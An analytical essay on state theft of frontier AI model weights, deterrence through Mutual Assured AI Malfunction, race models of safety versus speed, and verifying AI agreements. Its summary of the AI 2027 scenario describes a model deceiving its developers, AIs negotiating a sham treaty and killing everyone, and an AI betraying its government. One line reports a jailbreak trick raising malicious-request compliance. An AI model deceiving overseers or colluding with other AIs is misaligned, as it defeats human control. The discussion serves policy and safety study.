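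Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch authorities not to arrest Khan so that it could monitor him. A Dutch court convicted Khan of attempted espionage in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Khan denied stealing anything. Pakistan's first centrifuges nevertheless followed Urenco designs, and by about the mid-1980s the country could make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

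Khan's suppliers then became a sales network. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts in 1987, North Korea received centrifuges in the 1990s, and Libya began buying in 1997 and later obtained a bomb design as well. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, saying he had acted without the government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him, and Khan later retracted the confession. How much Pakistani officials knew is still disputed.

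The buyers still had to build or assemble thousands of precise machines and make them work together. Iran did not begin enriching uranium at Natanz until 2006, nineteen years after its first purchase, and Libya never got a plant running. A country that bought stolen weights would have nothing to manufacture and, if it owned enough suitable chips, might be using the model within days.

Banerjee thinks another state might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model, though he doubts it would be worth that if open models were close behind. Stolen weights would certainly become outdated faster than Khan's centrifuge designs did. Iran was still running centrifuges of the same basic type in the 2020s, because they can still enrich uranium for a bomb even after a rival builds better ones. Some dangerous abilities of a stolen model would last in the same way. A model that could guide a novice in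 making a biological weapon would be just as dangerous two years later, even if newer models were much better at programming.

A government that steals a model might not want to share it, because selling it would give up an advantage over the buyers and a public release would reveal the theft. But Khan's case suggests that the government may not be able to control the people who handle the stolen model. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if a model can help build weapons of mass destruction, its public release could be a far greater threat than its theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then use it. The United States and China therefore have a common interest in each other keeping such models secure, including any that one has stolen from the other.

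### The theft in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years. In it, an American company called OpenBrain leads, and the Chinese government has gathered the country's best researchers around DeepCent, a company with much less compute. Chinese intelligence has to decide whether to steal OpenBrain's current model or wait for a better one.

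In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in early 2027. Agent-2 is an unreleased model that has roughly tripled the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. An AI that monitors OpenBrain's network notices the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House, which has no doubt that a state was responsible. The government puts military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain's security team. The president also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do little damage because DeepCent's most important computers are by then in a well-defended, isolated complex. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

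The theft does not give China the lead. OpenBrain soon builds much better models, and Chinese leaders come to regret stealing Agent-2 instead of waiting a few months for Agent-3. By now OpenBrain's security is too good for them to try again. But DeepCent stays close. American officials prepare plans to attack Chinese data centres and begin to study an arms control treaty.

That autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest model is deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to stop using it, with DeepCent only about two months behind. The story has two endings, depending on their choice. In the first, they keep using the model, and the two countries' AIs later negotiate a sham peace treaty and eventually kill everyone. In the second ending, the Americans pause, rebuild their AI in a form they can understand, and still keep their lead.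 A later treaty relies on new chips that will run only an AI both governments have approved, though China's AI secretly betrays its own government during the negotiations.

The theft is the best-supported part of the AI 2027 scenario. A separate security forecast used RAND's levels to estimate what OpenBrain could stop and what China could do. It predicted that a leading company would be working towards SL3 at about this time, and the assessments reported in December 2026 put the two best-known American companies there. AI 2027 also gives reasons for China's shortage of compute and for the speed-up from Agent-2, although the speed-up depends on disputed forecasts.

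The political steps are less well supported. The scenario assumes that Beijing would take the risk, that the Americans would notice the theft almost immediately, and that they would be sure who had done it. A real president might have only a probable culprit and advisers who disagree. The decision to retaliate with sabotage, the sabotage's failure, and the restraint that keeps the confrontation around Taiwan from becoming a war are all plausible narrative choices. The treaties are the most speculative part, because they depend on AIs far more capable than any that existed when the scenario was written.

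Kokotajlo already thought 2028 more likely than 2027 when AI 2027 came out, and in December 2025 his group published a new forecasting model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its earlier model had. That revision concerned how fast AI would improve, not whether a state would steal it. Anthropic's estimate that research automation is plausible from early 2027 is closer to the scenario's original dates. A slower timetable would give a government more time to secure its companies, but it would also give spies more time to steal from them.

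### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. If the rival lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it might be able to disarm or coerce other countries. Either way, the government would have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, each government should hesitate to start such a project.

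They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They believe it already exists, because AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt and very hard to protect. A large data centre, for example, could take three to five times as long to build underground and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

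Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying on a developer's communications, devices and buildings. It then moves to covert acts, such as sabotaging a training run, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. The authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

They put the theft of model weights on the covert sabotage step, above ordinary spying. This fits the distinction between learning what a rival can do and taking the ability itself, though it is slightly odd because copying a file does not make the original malfunction. The placement implies that a government could treat a theft as an attack on its AI project, even if the thief considered it intelligence work.

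MAIM depends on spying, the lowest step on the ladder. A government that cannot see inside a rival's project does not know when to threaten it, what to sabotage, or whether the sabotage worked. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would also persuade governments to accept inspections, so that they need not rely on spies alone. They propose keeping everyday AI services out of the conflict and building data centres far from cities. They also suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences.

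### How a theft would change the threat

A theft could set off the sabotage that MAIM is meant to deter. If China copied a model that could automate AI research, American leaders might conclude that China suddenly had a dangerous project, with no construction or training run to warn them. They would want to act before DeepSeek or a military laboratory could run the model at scale. In *AI 2027*, the president responds this way.

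The break-in alone might raise fears of sabotage. An intruder who can copy a model can often also alter it, so a company that found one in its systems would have to consider whether its own copy had been changed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage harder to detect. The company could also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage, particularly if it had recently discovered a spy.

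A theft could also make sabotage useless. If China ruined an American training run to stop the project, but a finished version of the model had already reached Russia, the danger would remain. If the United States attacked a Chinese computer that held stolen weights, China could restore them from a backup in another city. The attacker would have to find every copy and could never be sure it had found them all.

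Chips would remain a possible target because nobody can copy them like a file. Damage to a large data centre or its power supply might keep a thief from running thousands of copies of the model for months. But the thief could still run a few elsewhere, and the attack would be far more visible and dangerous than quietly corrupting a training run. A theft could push a government determined to act into a more serious attack, because it would remove the mildest kind of sabotage as an option.

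Theft could also remove the motive for sabotage, because a government that keeps up by stealing has less to fear from its rival's lead. Hendrycks and colleagues advise superpowers not to try to be the only state with capable AI. This effect would last only while the thefts kept succeeding, and it would not reduce the risk of losing control, since two governments would now be running the same dangerous model.

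Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers could make thieves doubt a stolen model by announcing hidden weaknesses in its weights, whether or not they exist. The CIA similarly hoped that rigged chips would make Moscow distrust everything it stole. Such announcements would be easy to make, but they might also make the companies' own customers distrust the model.

### Objections to MAIM

A government may not detect a dangerous project in time, because satellites can find a data centre but not a better algorithm, and an AI that automates research could advance a long way in a few weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies is easy, since one unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program may be enough. They also hope AI inspectors will one day check a project and report only whether it complies with agreed limits.

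Their reply was reasonable for the companies of 2025, but it depends on security staying poor. If developers reach SL5, rival governments will see much less of the most important projects just as those projects become most threatening. A government that protects its models from theft might then alarm its rival without intending to. MAIM therefore conflicts with the security plans of Thiergart and her colleagues. Better security alone cannot resolve this conflict, so the rivals would need some other way to reassure each other.

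Critics also ask what would justify an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt superintelligence development, supported deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025) but argued that it needed clearer red lines, drawn early enough for rivals to react. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that defining the thresholds is an open-ended problem, and say that governments must make their escalation ladders clear to one another. Their most specific danger sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without human involvement.

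That line is easier to define than to observe. A company might let AI write nearly all its code and choose most of its experiments while a few people approved the results. An American official could honestly call this assisted research and a Chinese official a recursion. A rule against stealing weights would be clearer, because someone has either copied the file or not, but the victim might still be unable to prove the theft.

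Sabotage may fail to disable a project, because a developer can spread its work over many data centres and keep backups abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a few very large sites hold most of the relevant chips, though they allow that AI development may need less centralisation in the distant future. Security requirements could also keep development concentrated. Under the draft SL5 standard, each weight enclave must sit in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge might make training across several sites infeasible. Following the standard would make a company's models harder to steal, but it might also make the company's work easier to disable by attack.

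The most serious objection to MAIM is the danger of escalation. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack before the event they fear, based on an intelligence estimate that may be wrong, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the nuclear comparison in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and worried that MAIM could encourage preventive attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger of escalation by developing cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles and making each side's readiness to use them common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war.

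In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered several critics, mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. The original strategy paper dismisses a voluntary pause as unenforceable without verification, and predicts that an American project to monopolise superintelligence would provoke the attacks MAIM describes. The second point is persuasive because governments have sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes before, as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges showed, and may do the same to rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy.

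But Iran could not retaliate for Stuxnet by sabotaging a nuclear power's weapons programme, while China and the United States could each sabotage the other's data centres. They would also have poorer information than the nuclear superpowers had about each other's missiles. After a theft, the victim might have only days to judge whether the thief was about to use the model or only study it. The victim could ask through the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026, but the thief would have little reason to answer truthfully.

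## How theft changes the incentive to race

A government that discovers the theft of a frontier model has to decide whether to retaliate and how fast its own developers should build the next model. Building faster can make the next model less safe, because testing it and correcting its faults take time. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of the choice between speed and safety. Most leave out theft, but they include factors that a theft changes, such as the size of the lead and the hostility between rivals.

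### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

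Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds that success. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning would then be worth almost s − D to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The follower is indifferent when

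s − D = (1 − e)s

which gives s = D/e. If the leader chose more safety than this, the follower would cut corners and overtake it. If it chose less, it would be taking a risk it did not need to take. The leader therefore chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach it as a special case of a more general model.

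The table applies the formula to a theft, with invented numbers.

| Situation | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The theft halves the lead | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The theft also raises enmity | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| An agreement then lowers enmity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the last row, the agreement returns safety to its original level even though the thief keeps what it stole, because halving enmity exactly offsets halving the lead.

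The formula also implies that some thefts don't reduce safety. If enmity is 0.4, a theft that cuts the lead from 0.9 to 0.45 leaves the leader's safety at 1. Stolen weights alone would not usually eliminate the lead. But a theft that did would reduce the leader's safety to zero at any level of enmity above zero, so an agreement that reduced enmity without ending it could not restore safety.

The same rules can describe a theft that the leader does not notice. The leader still believes its lead is 0.4 and chooses a safety of 0.5, but its real lead is 0.2. The follower can now win with a safety just below 0.3. With enmity at 0.8, winning this way is worth almost 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.1 if it lets the leader win. So the follower wins the race, with about a 70 per cent chance of disaster. This is slightly lower than the 75 per cent chance after a theft the leader knows about, because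 the leader does not respond by cutting its own precautions.

### Measuring the lead in months

In this model, a lead of 1 equals the head start a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. Dividing a lead in months by the number of months that complete precautions would take therefore gives D, but neither number is well known.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" if Chinese companies had not distilled American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). A Commerce Department analysis gave a similar figure for the actual lead, putting the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (Axios, 2026, *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*).

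If Chhabra is right, distillation has halved the American lead, as in the table. But nobody can observe how long the lead would have been without distillation, and Chhabra's company was campaigning for tougher measures. Toner would presumably estimate a smaller loss, having judged in April that distillation was probably not the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that an extra year or two of work on alignment, meaning making AI reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. As a rough estimate, if complete precautions took 12 to 24 months, a lead of six to nine months would give a D between 0.25 and 0.75. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader could take only partial precautions anywhere in that range.

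The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a far lower estimate, that the safety rules people are actually proposing would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 per cent in the race, against a tenfold advantage in compute. On that estimate, American developers could follow all the rules even after a serious theft. But the post counts only the effect of specific regulations, while Amodei is guessing how long it would take to make much more powerful AI safe. His question is the relevant one if the danger is a disaster, but his answer is much less certain.

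### What spies reveal about the gap

Spying without stealing leaves the lead unchanged but lets each government learn how large it is. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give a 33 per cent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance is 56 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. So the same spying could raise the risk between bitter enemies but lower it between milder rivals.

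Emery-Xu and colleagues show that whether open knowledge makes a race more dangerous also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small advantage in performance brings victory. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. In a less decisive race, luck matters too, so cutting corners helps less. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with high enmity, open knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition only when the race is decisive enough that a state with a performance advantage of 0.2 would win more than about 77 per cent of the time.

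Two Cold War races illustrate these effects. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Better spying might have prevented some of the rush, although the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. In the satellite race, learning about the rival's progress sped up the work. President Dwight Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, which showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

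### When catching up makes a rival more careful

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead never increases safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe get a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) by letting states wait. In their model, two states gradually learn how to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or hold off until it has learned more.

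If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind has little chance of winning, that state holds off using the technology. A theft that brought it level with the leader would increase the danger, because it would then start using the technology. But if enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it is already taking the risk of using versions it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is behind but could still win by taking a short cut. Catching up makes the state less desperate, so the risk of disaster falls.

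*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a desperate follower. In the experiment, people played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but carried a growing risk to the player. Their unsafe choices depended on their position in the race, not on the level of risk or their attitude to it. However, the players risked only their own results, while a government that released a dangerous AI would also put other countries at risk.

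China might fit either case. It has capable developers, so the United States cannot count on it to give up, but it is unclear whether Beijing sees an American lead as nearly catastrophic. If it does, stealing could make China more patient. Either way, the theft would put more pressure on the United States by shortening its lead.

A theft can also leave two countries with the same dangerous model. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, because a careless rival can still cause a disaster. In one version, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. If enmity is 0.9 and both states contribute equally to the risk, each chooses only 55 per cent as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety mattered, provided that neither would have chosen complete safety.

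### Planning for the next theft

A company that expects thieves to copy its next AI model may invest less in it. These race models omit that effect because they take each competitor's capability as given. The effect is probably weak for American AI companies, because a Chinese intelligence service that steals a model does not take over their American customers. Distillation is more of a commercial threat, since the copier can sell a cheaper product. Even so, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, when American complaints about copying were also at their peak.

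Fear of theft may lead a developer to release a model sooner. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its rivals and spends three months testing a finished model, leaving six months in which nobody else has anything as good. If it expects theft to cut its lead to four months, the same testing leaves only one. The developer then has a reason to test less, particularly if its government wants to use the model for defence before a rival can use it for attack.

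Outsiders cannot distil a model until the developer lets them use it, so a developer that fears distillation more than a break-in may release its best model late, to fewer customers, or only to its own staff. A delay could leave more time for testing, but a company that uses the model internally to speed up its research might still be racing.

Theft changes the follower's incentives too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a former researcher at the Chinese company ByteDance who said that distillation let Chinese developers avoid investing in their own ways of producing training data. A follower that relies on copying can go more slowly for a while, but it comes to depend on the leader.

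This dependence means the leader loses less of its lead by slowing down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American AI would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Suppose the American lead is nine months and American developers delay their next model by three. The lead shrinks to six months if Chinese progress is completely independent, and stays at nine if it depends completely on copying. The truth is probably in between, so the more someone thinks China relies on copying, the less they should worry about losing the lead through an American slowdown.

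Theft may also reduce the fear of coming second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which this fear makes competitors deploy advanced AI early, however large the shared disaster might be. A state that holds back would still suffer if its rival caused the disaster, so restraint gives it only limited protection. But a state that expected to steal the winner's AI within months would lose less by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause more stable. However, a government could hardly announce that it planned to rely on stealing, and the expected winner might improve its security in response, which would restore the fear of coming second.

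Better security does harm if it stops developers from sharing safety research. Some safety methods also make a model more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. A company trying to protect its algorithmic secrets might therefore keep such a method to itself. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, and suggest sharing discoveries to reduce enmity.

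Sharing safety research does not always help. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology somewhat safer can encourage states to use more dangerous versions of it. In one of their examples, two states with low enmity do not use the most powerful version they can build while each attempt carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Once research brings the risk below about 17 per cent, both always use it, and the overall danger rises sharply. This is less of a problem between bitter rivals, they find, because such states would take the risk anyway and so benefit from any improvement in safety. On this reasoning, the United States and China gain most from sharing safety research when they trust each other least, but fear of theft also makes sharing hardest at those times.

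Theft could also make it harder for an AI leader to offer knowledge in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether future technology races could use the approach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries with nuclear weapons share civilian technology with countries that promise not to seek the weapons. A rival that had already stolen the knowledge on offer would have less reason to accept such a bargain.

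### The argument over a longer lead

Anthropic argues in *2028* that the United States and its allies should try to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. The company expects that if Chinese developers are close behind, American and Chinese firms will both release models faster with less testing, and governments will avoid safety rules for fear of losing. It wants the US government to close loopholes in chip controls, punish distillation, and help companies detect it. It also says that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Bessent said in May 2026 that a safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was leading, according to Axios.

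The race model supports the first part of this argument. If complete precautions take 12 to 24 months, an 18-month lead would give a D between 0.75 and 1.5, enough for nearly complete safety even at an enmity of 0.8. But the model assumes that the leader will spend its lead on safety, and a real leader might use it to get further ahead.

Anthropic also thinks it matters who wins. It fears that the Chinese government would use the most advanced AI for repression and military power, and argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These differences are real, but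 they concern misuse by customers and are weak evidence of which country would be more likely to lose control of a much more powerful AI.

Chinese state media saw the paper as an obstacle to diplomacy. Anthropic released it on 14 May, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called it "inexplicably ill-timed". The newspaper objected that Anthropic had urged Washington to slow China's AI development instead of calling for dialogue. Anthropic does support dialogue, but most of the measures it proposes are intended to hold China back.

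American critics question the goal of a lead over China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how a slightly better model would produce military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy moved from concern about AI misuse in general to concern about China in particular, and then to the sweeping export controls of October 2022.

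Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as having two priorities: avoiding anything that slows one's own AI development, and slowing down competitors. Anthropic now rejects the first but still wants to slow competitors. In September, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, with outside evaluators working inside each company. He also called for coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with governments such as China's. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation with China (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He concedes that a company at the front "accelerates the field".

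The critics' main worry corresponds to enmity in the race model. A longer lead makes the race safer only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. If a policy increases the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but also raises enmity from 0.8 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.5. Doubling the lead would make the race safer if enmity was already 0.8, because enmity could rise only by another quarter before reaching the model's maximum of 1. If enmity started at 0.4, it could more than double and cancel the gain.

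Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a state would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. A government that felt this way might attack a rival's data centres, and MAIM relies on the danger of such attacks for deterrence. The critics are right that a policy of overwhelming advantage could push China in that direction. Preventing theft is a less provocative way to protect a lead than cutting off a rival's chips, because it denies China only what American companies never agreed to give it. Anthropic combines the two, but a government could adopt the security measures without the rest.

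### What evidence would decide it

The effect of distillation on the American lead is the easiest part to test. Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that facilitated distillation. If American companies block most distillation and the Chinese lag grows by several months, with no large change in China's chip supply, his estimate will look much more plausible. If the lag hardly changes, theft was never the main threat to the lead.

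The outside evaluators that Amodei proposes could use companies' testing records to check whether a shorter lead makes them less careful. They could compare how long a company tests its models when its nearest rival is a year behind and when the rival is a month behind. Amodei's essay is weak evidence against the simplest version of the racing model, since he called for slower progress when the American lead was under a year. But the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting the evaluators, and he wanted other companies to join in limiting the pace.

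The effects of theft also depend on how decisive the competition is, which is uncertain. Anthropic warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. In such a contest, a lead of a few months would matter less, so theft would do less harm and a longer lead would bring less benefit. If AI soon takes over most AI research, a few months could matter much more.

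China's reaction to a longer American lead is the hardest thing to predict. The 2026 talks are consistent with Bessent's view that China negotiates because it is behind, but trade gave Beijing another reason to take part. If the American lead grows and China offers more on safety, that would support Anthropic's argument. If China instead leaves the talks and puts its AI projects under military protection, the critics' fears would look justified, though by then the policy would be difficult to reverse.

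## Verifying an AI agreement without exposing secrets

An agreement to limit AI can calm a race only if each government believes the other is complying. Governments need evidence for that, but much of the best evidence about an AI project is also worth stealing.

### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Rivals who agree to limit their weapons save money, but such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments could remove the fear of cheating by letting inspectors look wherever they like, but refuse because the inspectors would also learn other things, such as how best to attack a military base.

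Inspections under a deal must therefore reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting government would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected government can safely allow, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman put the first requirement into a formula. Without their discount for future benefits, a government complies if

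[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the government for complying, G is what it would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

If S is 10, G is 30, λ is 0.1 and k is 1, inspectors need only an 11 per cent chance of detecting the effort in each period. If the government can steal a finished model instead of training one, its chance of success rises to 0.3, its cost falls to almost nothing, and inspectors need about an 86 per cent chance of detection. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how theft could make the necessary inspections more intrusive than a government will tolerate.

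The trade-off is worse for a weapon that is small, quick to make or easily mistaken for something civilian, because inspectors then have to look in more places and more closely. It is also worse where the weapon shares a site with other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear bomb material, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning existing material into bombs, which might take them into many military bases. Training a frontier model is more like producing the material, while running a stolen model is more like making the bomb, which is quick and easily hidden.

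Inspecting AI poses a further difficulty because an inspector with full access to a model might be able to copy it, whereas one who examines a missile cannot leave with it.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy has undermined arms control before. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without inspections. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, which their spies could count.

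Coe and Vaynman also say that domestic quarrels over arms control are difficult only because this trade-off is usually severe, which seems too strong. The US Senate's 1999 vote against the test ban was highly partisan, and many opponents had objections unrelated to inspection. In 1946, Stalin wanted a bomb regardless of what inspectors might have seen.

### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

A report published on 5 November 2026 shows how the trade-off works in AI even without a hostile government. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave METR data on its training methods, compute use and unreleased models' test scores, along with forecasts and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were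 improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

An agreement to prevent AI from taking over AI research would need answers to much the same question. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that these confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

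The data that would let a foreign government check METR's conclusion could also help its own companies catch up. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, since OpenAI could have used the same information. But the Chinese government would hardly accept an American nonprofit's word about an American company, just as the US government would hardly accept a Chinese institute's report on DeepSeek with most of the best evidence removed.

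The arrangement still offers a partial model for a treaty. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Treaty inspectors could report in the same way. But both governments would have to trust them, and the inspectors would go home knowing the secrets they had left out.

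### What each method would reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks on compliance with an AI agreement: security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence gathering.

Together, these layers would have to show that declared models came from the declared training, that the models meet the agreed rules, that known data centres are doing nothing else, and that no large data centre is hidden. A cheat would attack the weakest of these checks.

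| Method | What it could show | What it could give away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | How much compute a country has | Where to attack it | Feasible for new chips |
| Satellites and site visits | Which large data centres exist | Their layout and importance | Available |
| Records of training runs | Whether a run matched its description | Code, data and copies of the model | Needs research |
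| Taps between chips | What the chips exchanged | Possibly the model weights | Needs research |
| Security features in chips | What the chips ran | Almost anything, if the chip has a hidden flaw | Trusted versions need research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What the staff know | Algorithmic secrets | Available |
| Intelligence | Potentially any violation | Whatever the spies find | In use |

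AI chips are easiest to track at the factory, because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and argues that inspectors could follow each new AI chip from production to an approved data centre. Existing chips are harder to find. Of about 20 million frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but identified data centres holding only 15 per cent. Intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

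A register of chips would not help anyone copy a model. But a government that expected sabotage might see a list of its data centres as a list of targets, much as the Soviet Union could have seen the survey proposed in the Baruch Plan.

Inspectors could visit a data centre, install tamper-evident cameras, and measure its electricity use. These checks reveal roughly how busy the chips are, but little about what they are computing. The checks could still expose the timing of an important project.

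A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick two consecutive copies, load the earlier one onto a trusted computer, and repeat the declared training to see whether it produced the later one. They would then use power meters to check whether the declared work accounted for all the compute at the site.

This check needs the developer's code, data and partly trained model, which together are worth more to a rival than the finished weights alone. It is also imprecise. If the measurements at a site with 100,000 chips had a 5 per cent margin of error, 5,000 chips could be used for secret work without being detected.

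**Taps and chip features.** A tap between chips would give much more detail because it would intercept the data they exchange. Anyone who secretly controlled the tap might be able to reconstruct the model, so Mauricio Baker and colleagues want both governments to vet the equipment. Security features inside the chips could leave the smallest margins of error, but a government would have to trust that a rival's chip designers had not hidden a way to spy on it or switch the chips off.

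*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to avoid some of this distrust by monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world instead of relying on individual chips. This would provide raw evidence of how the site used its compute. The method does not address undeclared data centres.

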